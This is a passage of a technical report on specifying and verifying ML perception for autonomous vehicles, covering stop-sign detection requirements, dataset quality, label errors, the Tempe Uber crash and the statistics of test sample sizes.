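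The position requirement needs a separate check. Hawkins proposes calculating distances from the images to show that a box overlap poor enough to fail the score also means a position error above the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the score is no stricter than necessary, but safety requires the converse, that any position error above 1.2 metres makes the detection fail.

A bounding box that is accurate enough for a benchmark may not be accurate enough for estimating distance. Suppose the system estimates the distance to a sign from the size of its box, and the box is 10 percent too small in both width and height. If the smaller box lies inside the true one, the intersection over union is 0.9², or 0.81, which most benchmarks would accept. But a sign 80 metres away would appear to be 80/0.9, or about 89 metres away, an error of nearly 9 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres at that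 distance, the box size would have to be right to about 1.5 percent, which corresponds to an intersection over union of about 0.97.

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. It says that where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must report no stop sign in more than 99 percent of such frames, or that 99 percent is the highest permitted probability of a false detection. Under the second reading, a component that falsely reported a sign in 98 frames out of 100 would comply. Hawkins clearly intends the first, since he is worried about rear-end collisions, but a supplier with a poor detector could defend the second. The requirement would be unambiguous if it read "In frames without a stop sign on the planned path, the component shall report one in fewer than 1 percent".

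### From frames to signs

The allocated requirement sets a detection rate per frame, but the vehicle-level target is to miss at most 1 sign in 500, using the invented figures. Whether detecting the sign in 95 percent of frames is enough depends on how the decision component uses those detections. Suppose it examines 30 frames, or one second of video, and brakes if the sign is detected in at least 20 of them. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that starts looking 80 metres from the sign then has 60 metres left to stop. It must brake at 3.3 metres per second squared, slightly harder than the 3 assumed earlier.

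The car misses a sign if the detector is wrong in at least 11 of the 30 frames. If errors are independent and each has a probability of 0.05, the chance of this is

Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95³⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 11 to 30

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 30. The sum is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so the car would miss roughly one sign in ten million, far fewer than the target allows.

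Now suppose the errors are fully correlated, so that the detector recognises each sign in all 30 frames or in none. If it is right in 95 percent of frames, it never recognises 5 percent of the signs. The detector meets its requirement in both cases, but here the car misses 25 of the 500 signs, which is 25 times the permitted number.

The car could miss even more signs than it would under full correlation. With full correlation, the detector gets all 30 frames of a missed sign wrong, but 11 wrong frames are enough to make the car miss it. An error rate of 5 percent allows an average of 1.5 wrong frames per sign. If the detector got exactly 11 frames wrong for some signs and none wrong for the others, it could fail on 13.6 percent of signs (1.5/11), and the car would miss 68 of 500.

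False detections can also cluster. Hawkins mentions trees and advertising boards that the model might mistake for stop signs, and a board stays in view for many frames. Over 1,000 miles at 20 metres per second, the camera records about 2.4 million frames. If 1 percent of these contained a false detection, in runs of 30, the 20-of-30 rule would filter out none of the runs, and the car would detect about 800 phantom signs, or one every mile and a quarter.

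A better requirement would limit both the number of phantom signs per mile and the share of signs for which fewer than 20 of the 30 frames are right. Engineers would not have to assume that errors in different frames are independent, but they would have to test on many separate signs, because a thousand frames of the same sign count as only one sign.

### Detection scores and driving results

Detectors A and B are deliberately extreme, and real detectors might be less so. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether detection scores predict how well a car drives. They trained eight detectors for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 models. They then tested each model in a simulated car on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense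 traffic, keeping the tracker, planner and controller the same.

They then compared several scores with the number of collisions and with a driving score that combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Ignoring its sign, it ranges from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

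| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed to average precision | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the planned path caused by detection errors | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
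| Displacement of the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell because this weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

These results support comparing detectors by average precision, which takes about four minutes per model to measure, while the driving test takes three days. They are less helpful for setting a threshold, because the correlation shows that cars with higher-scoring detectors tended to crash less, not that 0.90 is high enough. Even for ranking, a correlation of 0.805 leaves about a third of the variation in the driving score unexplained (1 − 0.805²). With only 16 models, the correlation's rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.93.

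The experiment also gave the detection scores some advantages. Schreier and colleagues calculated them from the same drives that produced the collisions, whereas a developer would use a separate test set. The car received its lane position and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so the study covers detecting other road users but not signs. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one planner and that another might react differently to the same errors.

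Researchers study whether an end-to-end model's planning scores predict how well it drives. An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with a recording, while a closed-loop test lets the model drive, so its actions affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between a composite open-loop planning score and closed-loop driving across eight methods. But an older measure, distance from the recorded path, had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, which was not statistically significant. UniAD had the smallest such distance among comparable methods but the second-worst driving score.

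*iPad* (2025), a study of one driving model, reports that across 20 versions saved during training, those that did better on open-loop collision measures tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The likely reason is that the recorded cars and pedestrians in the open-loop tests did not react to the model's car, as real ones would. A requirement to score well on those measures could have led the developers to choose a version that drove worse, even though the requirement is obviously connected with safety.

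### Causal models of the environment

The frame calculation depended on whether errors cluster. To judge that, engineers need to know what causes the errors. A causal model records this as a diagram of variables, such as fog, contrast and detection, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each variable has a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, for each combination of causes. Engineers can then set a variable, for example by adding fog, and trace the effects through to the vehicle.

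Suppose one sign in ten stands in fog, where the detector is right in 59 percent of frames, and the others stand in clear air, where it is right in 99 percent. Overall, it is right in 95 percent of frames. Even if its errors are independent at a given level of fog, the detector recognises a foggy sign in fewer than 20 of 30 frames about 75 percent of the time. The car therefore misses about 7.5 percent of all signs, or 37 in 500. Engineers cannot simply multiply the frame probabilities, because fog is a common cause of errors in successive frames, and a diagram that includes fog shows this. Hawkins's second refined requirement guards against this case by requiring the model to reach the same score at every level of fog. He cannot write such a requirement for a common cause that is missing from his list.

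A causal model can also reveal a condition that affects the car but not the camera. The listed conditions, such as glare and damage to the sign, all change the image. Snow on the road also lengthens the braking distance. If the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so detecting every sign at 80 metres would still be too late. Hawkins says that the distance should allow for worst-case braking in adverse conditions but gives no figures. A reviewer who saw an arrow from weather to braking distance in the model would know to ask for them.

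In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton (2026) recommends causal models of both the environment and the system because they allow more rigorous statements about whether a set of safety requirements is complete and consistent. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* combines causal links with probabilities and fixed rules to derive requirements from a hazard analysis, and gives examples from driving. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose a workflow that turns experts' prior knowledge into requirements on the machine learning model and its data.

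Heyn and colleagues call their work a vision paper, and the case for causal models is still mainly an argument from principle. A fair test would be to give the same system to two teams, one with a causal model and one with an ordinary checklist, and count the missing requirements each team found. Much would depend on the experts who drew the causal diagram, since they can omit a cause from it as easily as from a checklist.

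### Thresholds from human performance

The list of conditions for the stop-sign detector includes "high" fog without defining how thick that is. Hawkins wants the model to be at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a competent human driver. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) shows how engineers could turn such a comparison into a number.

They first put different kinds of distortion on a common scale using visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure of image quality that equals 1 if a distorted image is as good as the original. They defined visual change as 1 − VIF, or as 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. They then applied eight distortions, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, to photographs.

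Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each image showed a car. They sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the level at which people did significantly worse than on the original images. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and they gave the same answer as for the original up to 0.91. The resulting requirements are that frost must not reduce the model's accuracy at visual changes up to 0.84 or make its answers less consistent at changes up to 0.91.

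None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some came close, including ResNet50, a standard network that classified 99.53 percent of the original images correctly and 99.08 percent of the images with added noise. Others did much worse, and the accuracy of one fell by about eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

The method gives engineers a reason for choosing the range of conditions, which is often the least justified part of a robustness requirement. But the accuracy requirement is relative. In one of the paper's examples, a network satisfies it despite classifying only a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness. Engineers would also need an absolute accuracy threshold.

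The limits also depend on the experiment. More participants would make smaller drops statistically significant, which could lower the limit. On a second, lower-resolution set of images, the limit for frost was 0.61, and Hu and colleagues state that their thresholds do not carry over to other kinds of images. For stop signs, engineers would have to repeat the experiment with images from the car's camera. They would also have to decide how long participants may look at each image, since a driver approaching a sign sees it for several seconds.

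Matching human eyesight might still not make the car safe. Drivers who cannot see well in fog can slow down, so a car that recognises signs as well as they do but keeps its speed is more dangerous.

### The missing requirement in the Tempe crash

All these methods start from a written requirement. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and lit by street lights.

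The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported, but it kept reclassifying her and could not predict her path. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the accident report quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At 20 metres per second, the speed in the stop-sign example, a car covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is enough to brake gently to a halt. In 1.2 seconds it covers 24 metres, and stopping within that distance would take full emergency braking.

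NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the failure of the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, not the missing requirement. She had been watching a video on a mobile device. But her job was to catch the system's mistakes, so her failure does not rule out the missing requirement as a cause too. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the technology could have met such a requirement. The same report notes that the unit that tested the cars had no formal safety plan.

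Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as a notable example of an accident linked to inadequate safety requirements. A specification can easily contain a similar gap. In one AMLAS example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing. A detector could meet this requirement and still ignore everyone who crosses elsewhere. That is acceptable if another requirement covers those pedestrians, but an engineer who only checked the refined requirements against this one would not find out whether one does.

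A review could have exposed the problem in Tempe if someone had asked where people cross roads. Simulation would have needed a scenario with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk to expose it. A causal model in which people entered the road only at crosswalks would have contained the same mistake.

### Why nobody can prove the list complete

A set of safety requirements is complete if every system that meets it is safe in every situation it could encounter. Engineers can sometimes check every state of a machine with a known number of states, but nobody has a list of every situation that can occur on a public road. The operational design domain narrows the possibilities, but it describes them by a limited number of features, and two situations with the same features can differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, "urban road, dry, night, street lights, pedestrian" fits both a person waiting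 at a crosswalk and a person pushing a bicycle across four lanes.

Adding features does not solve the problem. The stop-sign example already has 1,728 combinations of conditions. Twenty more yes-or-no features would raise that to about 1.8 billion and still leave out any feature that nobody had thought of. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly expect of a system and what its requirements state. They consider it very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for an open environment, and harder still to write a complete one.

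Defenders of these methods mostly accept this and aim for a weaker goal, completeness relative to a causal model. Engineers can try to show that the requirements cover every hazardous path in the model, and critics can challenge the result by naming a missing variable. Burton concedes that some uncertainty is inevitable because the environment and the system are so complex.

Structured checklists can make reviews depend less on reviewers' imagination. Hu and colleagues chose their image distortions from CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,470 ways a computer-vision process can go wrong, from the light source to the observer. They judged 954 entries relevant to changes in a single image. They removed entries about timing, which a single image cannot show, so a team concerned with consecutive missed frames would need to restore them.

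Shahbeigi and Hawkins think the practical approach is to write a partial specification and use monitors to check the system while it operates. Hawkins and colleagues expect teams to revise the requirements as they learn more, and to state their assumptions in the safety argument. This is reasonable for assumptions that somebody has noticed. If Uber's team had recognised that they were assuming pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, they could have written this down, and a reviewer might have objected.

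Engineers can also estimate how often a system will meet something new. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the engineers sort them into kinds, and 20 of those kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind at 20/10,000, or 0.2 percent. This figure does not measure how dangerous the new kind would be. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort the records, and would be zero if they filed every encounter under "pedestrian".

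## Data as part of the specification

Before engineers can sort encounters with pedestrians into kinds, they must decide who counts as a pedestrian. Nobody can write complete rules for recognising one, so developers convey that decision through thousands of images in which people have labelled the pedestrians. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets.

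A labelling rule can change a safety requirement without anyone editing its text. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of driving images. Annotators were asked whether each object was a real human and what the person was doing, and only people who were standing, walking or running counted as pedestrians. Under this rule, someone who has fallen in the road is not a pedestrian, so a detector could miss everyone lying down and still find 100 percent of the labelled pedestrians.

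### Test data as the requirement

Three engineers at the car supplier DENSO propose using this dependence on data deliberately, by making the specification of the test data serve as the requirement on the model (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*). Test data split from the same pool as the training data may not resemble the conditions the car will encounter, so they suggest that the developer and the customer first agree which conditions the test data must contain, in what proportions, and how well the model must perform in each. The developer then designs the training data to reach that performance.

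The paper illustrates this with a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rain, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rain, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The daytime figures include a higher share of pedestrians because more of them are out during the day. A reviewer can question a table like this before anyone trains a model. For example, if the car will work mainly as a night taxi, 40 percent of images at night is too few.

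Kuwajima and colleagues leave several problems open. They have no method for showing that the list of conditions is complete, and every added condition multiplies the number of cells. Traffic also changes after the car goes on sale, so the test data slowly stop matching it. Some properties cannot be measured by testing on a fixed set of images, such as whether a change too slight for people to notice would make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

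The table also constrains only the attributes it lists. Two sets of 10,000 images could both match it, even if all the rainy daytime images in one set came from a single afternoon. A test-data specification makes part of the requirement explicit, but engineers still have to check that the specification is the right one.

### Dataset verification and dataset validation

Dataset verification checks whether the data meet their stated requirements, while dataset validation checks whether those requirements are right for the intended use. Suppose a team developing a self-driving car requires 10,000 images taken at night and collects them all on lit city streets. The dataset passes verification but fails validation if the car will also drive on unlit country roads.

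ISO/PAS 8800 covers the two activities in separate clauses. Hawkins describes checking data against stated data requirements as "validating" the data, as do Paterson and colleagues, but this report calls that dataset verification. Paterson and colleagues still separate the two questions in their safety argument, claiming first that the data satisfy the data requirements and second that those requirements are sufficient for developing a model that meets its safety requirements. A written justification supports the second claim and may need expert review and statistical analysis.

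That justification depends on tracing each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises how ISO/PAS 8800 derives requirements on the AI system from functional safety and SOTIF requirements, and then derives data requirements from those on the AI system. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, find that researchers have done little to make such requirements measurable and traceable. They list properties a team could specify, including the number of distinct objects, the distance driven in each country, and the weather and lighting.

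### Five requirements for the stop-sign data

Hawkins groups his data requirements under four properties. Relevance is how well the data represent the vehicle and its surroundings, and accuracy mainly concerns the labels. Balance concerns the number of examples in each class, and completeness is whether the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. His data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, for a vehicle that will drive in the UK.

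| Property | Requirement | How Hawkins checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images sufficiently represent those from the vehicle's camera | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and the resolution identical |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team looks for irrelevant German signs and removes them |
| Accuracy | Each bounding box contains the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it | Labellers receive training, and the team inspects a random sample of boxes |
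| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife signs into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Samples represent each viable combination of conditions | The team counts samples by condition, finds too little heavy rain, and adds synthetic images |

The camera check is limited because identical resolution guarantees only the same number of pixels. Suppose both cameras produce images 1,920 pixels wide, but the recording camera's field of view is 60 degrees and the car's is 100. A sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away would span about 16 pixels in the recorded images and 8 in the car's. Requiring comparable performance may rule out such a difference, but Hawkins gives no figures, and "sufficiently representative" has no threshold. A direct check would be to film the same signs with both cameras and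 compare the model's scores on the two sets of images.

Hawkins also starts training from an autonomous truck's network, on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar enough. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) warn in *Towards Safer Cities* that trucks' higher sensor positions can make perception models transfer less well between trucks and cars. The reported checks cover the German images but not the truck's data, which also shaped the model.

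Removing irrelevant German signs from the dataset does not add the UK signs that Germany lacks, or images of signs on British roads, where traffic keeps left. Some signs also look alike but differ in meaning. A "50" sign means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany but 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour, in the UK. The stop sign looks much the same in both countries, so using the German images is easier to justify for stop signs than for speed limits.

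The requirement that each bounding box contain the whole sign doesn't limit the size of the box, so a dataset in which every box covers the entire image would comply. The requirement also applies only to boxes that exist. If a labeller overlooks a sign, there is no box to inspect, so a random sample of boxes will not reveal the omission. Finding overlooked signs would require searching whole images.

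Merging the wildlife signs into one class makes the class sizes more balanced, but the model can no longer learn to tell a deer warning from a cattle warning. This is harmless only if the car should respond to both in the same way.

Completeness is the hardest requirement to meet. Pairing each of the 43 classes with each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions gives 74,304 cases, more than the 52,000 images. Many combinations may not be viable, but Hawkins does not say how many are. The shortage he reports is also in a single condition rather than a combination. A dataset could have many images of heavy rain and many of half-hidden signs, but none of a half-hidden sign in heavy rain. At 30 frames per sign, the 52,000 images would show only about 1,700 different signs.

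*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a smaller set of scenarios. Its dataset covers four types of route, each under fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. One further recording in good light brings the total to 25 scenarios. This is manageable, but the dataset has no separate scenario for fog in the dark.

### Synthetic fog, rain and glare

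To fill the gaps, Hawkins's team adds fog with simple mathematical models, and rain and glare with generative AI. A common fog model gives each pixel the colour

*I* = *J*e^(−*βd*) + *A*(1 − e^(−*βd*))

where *J* is its colour in clear air, *A* the colour of the fog, *d* the distance to the object and *β* the density of the fog. With *β* at 0.015 per metre, a sign keeps 74 percent of its contrast at 20 metres but only 30 percent at 80 metres. A cruder model that fogs the whole image evenly could leave distant signs too easy to see, and those are the signs the car most needs to detect early.

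The team inspects a random sample of the generated images to confirm that they are relevant and accurate. People can judge whether an image looks like rain, but not whether a detector will respond to it as it would to real rain. This risk is greatest when the same generator supplies both the development and the verification images, because a detector that has learned the generator's peculiarities will then pass verification. Hawkins has people outside the development team create the verification data, but they also alter images artificially when they cannot obtain real ones. Testing the detector on even a few hundred real images of heavy rain, kept for verification, would show whether its scores on synthetic images can be trusted.

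### Balanced classes and the frequencies met in use

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error. If 90 of every 100 people in the training data are adults on foot, the model can do well on average while learning little about wheelchair users. Developers therefore often balance the classes, although this can make a model report rare classes too readily, because it has learned from data in which they were common.

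Verification has a different aim. If a requirement limits how often the detector may be wrong on the road, the score must reflect who is on the road. Suppose the detector must find at least 91 percent of people, and that in use 90 percent of them are adults on foot, 8 percent are children and 2 percent are wheelchair users. Two invented detectors give these results:

| | Adults on foot | Children | Wheelchair users | Score at frequencies in use | Score on balanced data |
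|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 94% | 85% | 70% | 92.8% (pass) | 83.0% (fail) |
| Detector D | 90% | 95% | 97% | 90.5% (fail) | 94.0% (pass) |

Neither detector changes between the last two columns. A team testing on balanced data would reject detector C, which meets the requirement, and accept detector D, which does not.

Detector C passes but still misses three in ten wheelchair users, which mainly shows that the requirement needs a separate threshold for each group. A test sample that matched how often each group appears in practice would also contain few wheelchair users. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect verification data to over-represent realistic but difficult cases, and Hawkins adds images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs.

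Engineers can collect as many difficult cases as they need and still have the overall detection rate reflect the frequencies met in use, provided they score each group separately instead of pooling all the images. The overall rate is then Σ *wᵢrᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is group *i*'s share in use and *rᵢ* is its detection rate. If wheelchair users make up 2 percent of cases in use, their detection rate has a weight of 2 percent, even if the verification data contains a thousand of them.

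The team must know what share of driving happens in each condition, which depends on where people drive. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) bases its target mix on real driving, with 84 percent of the data from daytime, 9 percent from night and 7 percent from twilight. Roads are dry in 70 percent of the data, wet in 25 percent, and covered in snow or ice in 5 percent. These shares would be wrong for a car driven in northern Sweden in winter.

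### Label errors near the threshold

Even with the right mix, a score is only as good as the labels. Suppose a detector may miss at most 9 percent of pedestrians and misses 8 percent of the labelled ones, so it passes. Labellers tend to overlook small or half-hidden people, who are also hard for a detector. If they overlooked a share *u* of all pedestrians, the true miss rate is

*m* = (1 − *u*)*m*ₗ + *u m*ᵤ

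where *m*ₗ is the miss rate for labelled people and *m*ᵤ the rate for unlabelled ones. With *u* at 10 percent and *m*ᵤ at 40 percent, the true rate is 11.2 percent, and the detector should have failed. The result is already wrong once labellers overlook more than about 3 percent of pedestrians. Meanwhile, each unlabelled person the detector does find counts as a false detection.

Labels on things that are not people have the opposite effect. If 3 percent of the labels mark posters or shadows, which the detector correctly ignores, a true miss rate of 7 percent is measured as 9.8 percent, and a good detector fails. A larger verification set would narrow the confidence interval in either case but would not remove the error.

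Errors of this size do occur. In 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels, Penquitt and colleagues found that between 18 and 49 percent of pedestrians had no label or a badly placed one. The 18 percent figure excludes small and ambiguous pedestrians and regions the original labellers had marked as "don't care". Even under the strictest criteria, 42 pedestrians had no label at all, which is more than 4 percent of the number originally labelled.

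Correcting the labels is difficult. Automated methods, which look for disagreements between a detector and the labels, missed up to 66 percent of the errors. Low-effort manual checks introduced more errors than they removed. The reliable labels required 48 answers per box on average, which took about two minutes.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) extended the work to seven object classes in KITTI and to three other datasets. The new labels were meant to cover every visible object in the chosen classes, and they raised the number of labelled objects by 60 percent in KITTI but only 5 percent in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Much of the KITTI increase comes from small objects and "don't care" regions, so not all of it reflects labelling errors. An expert review found that the new labels still omitted about 12 percent of visible objects in KITTI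 and 4 percent in Cityscapes.

The new labels changed the detectors' scores substantially. YOLOv8-L, a standard detector, fell from an average precision of 74.7 to 26.7 on KITTI, but rose from 38.1 to 44.4 on Cityscapes. The paper describes the ranking of models as largely stable, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO, which searches for objects named in text, moved from fourth of six to first. This is probably because detectors trained on the original KITTI labels had learned to ignore what the labellers ignored, so they met the specification in those labels but not the one in the new labels.

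### Conditions missing from driving datasets

Careful labelling cannot make up for conditions missing from the data. *SCOUT* (2025) defines a dataset's coverage as how fully it includes the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD, but notes that exposing a system to all of them is impractical. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) surveys driving datasets and finds that several widely used ones include night and rain, while fewer document fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads. Combinations of conditions are even scarcer when data is collected without seeking them out. If darkness and snow or ice occurred independently at the frequencies in *Data Scaling Laws*, 1,000 hours of driving would include about four and a half hours of snow or ice at night.

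Datasets are also unevenly spread across countries. Kroth and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 48 of 191 datasets came from Europe (half of those from Germany) and 40 from the United States. A UK developer who uses German images therefore has few local alternatives. Coverage also varies by vehicle type. The first public dataset recorded from a truck appeared only in 2025, and Kroth and colleagues found no large public dataset for city buses. Low bridges and overhanging branches, which a car driver can usually ignore, are largely absent from current data.

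Kroth and colleagues propose comparing the defined ODD with the recorded one. Engineers break each intended scenario down into elements such as road layout, roadside structures, weather and other road users, then look for elements the dataset lacks. Datasets rarely include the exact weather, but engineers can estimate it afterwards from a weather service, using the time and place of the recording. Maps help them find places to record next, such as narrow junctions or tram crossings, and they repeat the comparison after each recording. The maps do not show roadworks or the behaviour of other road users, so engineers still depend on chance to capture these.

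## Testing the trained model against its requirement

Once the developers have chosen a model, testers check it against its refined requirements. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to derive test cases that cover the requirements across the input space, and to give each one pass and fail criteria. They must test the model by itself if it can run alone, and again as part of the complete AI system. The results should also give confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. This is harder to show because testers can only look for behaviour that somebody has thought of.

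With conventional software, engineers also read the code and measure how much of it the tests have executed. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning, concludes that neither technique works for deep neural networks. A conventional program might have a branch that runs only when it is raining, and a coverage tool can report that no test has reached it. A typical neural network runs the same calculations on every image, so testing it on a single image executes nearly all the code. Testers therefore have to derive test cases from the requirement and the input space.

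### Deriving test cases

ISO/PAS 8800 takes four methods for this from ISO 26262, and expects testers to combine them.

*Analysis of requirements* comes first. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how reviewers check that each requirement is unambiguous, covers only one thing, is consistent with the others and can be verified. Reviewers would catch the ambiguous limit on false stop signs, since two testers could write opposite pass criteria for it.

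*Equivalence classes* are groups of inputs that the system should treat alike, so a few examples can represent the whole group. Each of the four levels of rain in the stop-sign requirement is one such class. For a conventional program, one test per class may be enough. But a neural network can succeed on one image of medium rain and fail on the next, so testers need many examples from each class.

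*Boundary values* lie at the edges of a class, where programmers often make mistakes, such as writing "less than" instead of "at most". For the stop-sign detector, boundary values include a sign almost 80 metres away and the thickest fog in the ODD. Hawkins's verification data contain extra images at these extremes.

*Error guessing* relies on experience. Hawkins's team asked domain experts which combinations of conditions are hard for human drivers or had caused problems for earlier autonomous systems.

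Testers can rarely try every combination of conditions, and the stop-sign requirement has 1,728. Each combination of its six conditions contains 15 pairs of values, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, so about 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pair. This method, called pairwise testing, can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as fog, low light and a half-hidden sign, so testers add combinations they suspect will cause failures.

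### Criteria and testers

The testers set the criteria before they see any results, because afterwards they could probably find a criterion that the model meets. The criteria must define what counts as a failure and how much evidence is enough. Under the earlier decision rule, the car misses a stop sign if the detector is right in fewer than 20 of 30 frames. The invented vehicle-level figure allows the car to miss at most 0.2 percent of signs. If it misses 3 of 1,500 in the test, it meets that limit exactly, but with so few misses the true rate could easily be twice as high.

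One solution is to require the whole confidence interval to be on the right side of the threshold. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on specifying a text dataset, uses this rule, so a score exactly at the threshold never passes.

The testers should also be independent of the developers, like the outsiders who created Hawkins's verification data. A developer who forgot temporary signs at roadworks when collecting the training data will probably forget them again when collecting the test data. The detector would then score high even though nobody had tested it on temporary signs. Outsiders also overlook things, but not necessarily the same things as the developers, and they have less reason to reject a difficult image as unfair.

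The testers then freeze the model version, run it with the pre-processing and confidence threshold it will have in the car, record all the results, and check them against the criteria.

### Tests without a failure

The simplest criterion allows no failures at all. If the true miss rate is *p* and the signs are independent, the chance of a detector getting through *n* signs without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can exclude a miss rate of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence if this chance is below 0.05, which requires

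*n* > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Testers need 59 stop signs without a miss to exclude a miss rate of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, and 1,497 to exclude 0.2 percent. The number needed is approximately 3/*p*, where *p* is the miss rate to be excluded. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same formula for fatal accidents and shows that the 3 becomes about 9.2 at 99.99 percent confidence. Excluding a miss rate of 0.2 percent at that level would take about 4,600 signs.

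The 95 percent confidence level means that a detector with a miss rate of 0.2 percent or more would pass at most one such test in 20. It is not the probability that a detector that has passed is good enough, which also depends on how good the submitted detectors usually are.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 0.1 percent of signs, half the permitted rate, has a 22 percent chance of detecting all 1,497 signs.

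### Tests with some failures

Testers can allow a few misses if they use more signs. Suppose the detector misses *k* of *n* signs. The upper limit on its miss rate, *p*ᵤ, is the rate at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of 0.05:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ᵤⁱ (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for *i* from 0 to *k*

This is the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. The detector passes if *p*ᵤ is no higher than the permitted rate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an equivalent rule that is more convenient for planning: put the permitted rate into the sum in place of *p*ᵤ, and the detector passes if the result is at most 0.05. Testers can use this rule to work out how many misses they can accept before they collect any images. For a permitted rate of 0.2 percent, it gives the following options:

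| Misses allowed | Signs needed | Chance that a detector with a 0.1 percent miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 | 22% |
| 1 | about 2,370 | 31% |
| 5 | about 5,250 | 57% |
| 10 | about 8,480 | 77% |

A detector with a miss rate of 0.2 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing any of these tests, so adding signs mainly makes a good detector less likely to fail. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) plans perception tests so that a good system has at least an 80 percent chance of passing. Here that would take about 9,700 signs, with up to 12 misses allowed.

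The number of test items needed to verify a recall requirement depends heavily on the detector's true recall. *KinyaMed* calculates that showing a recall of at least 0.91 takes 365 test items if the true recall is 0.95, but 1,535 if it is 0.93.

For a two-sided 95 percent interval, testers replace 0.05 with 0.025 when finding the upper limit. The lower limit is the miss rate at which *k* or more misses has a probability of 0.025. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives a shortcut that uses the beta distribution, which most statistical software includes. For 3 misses in 1,500 signs, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.58 percent.

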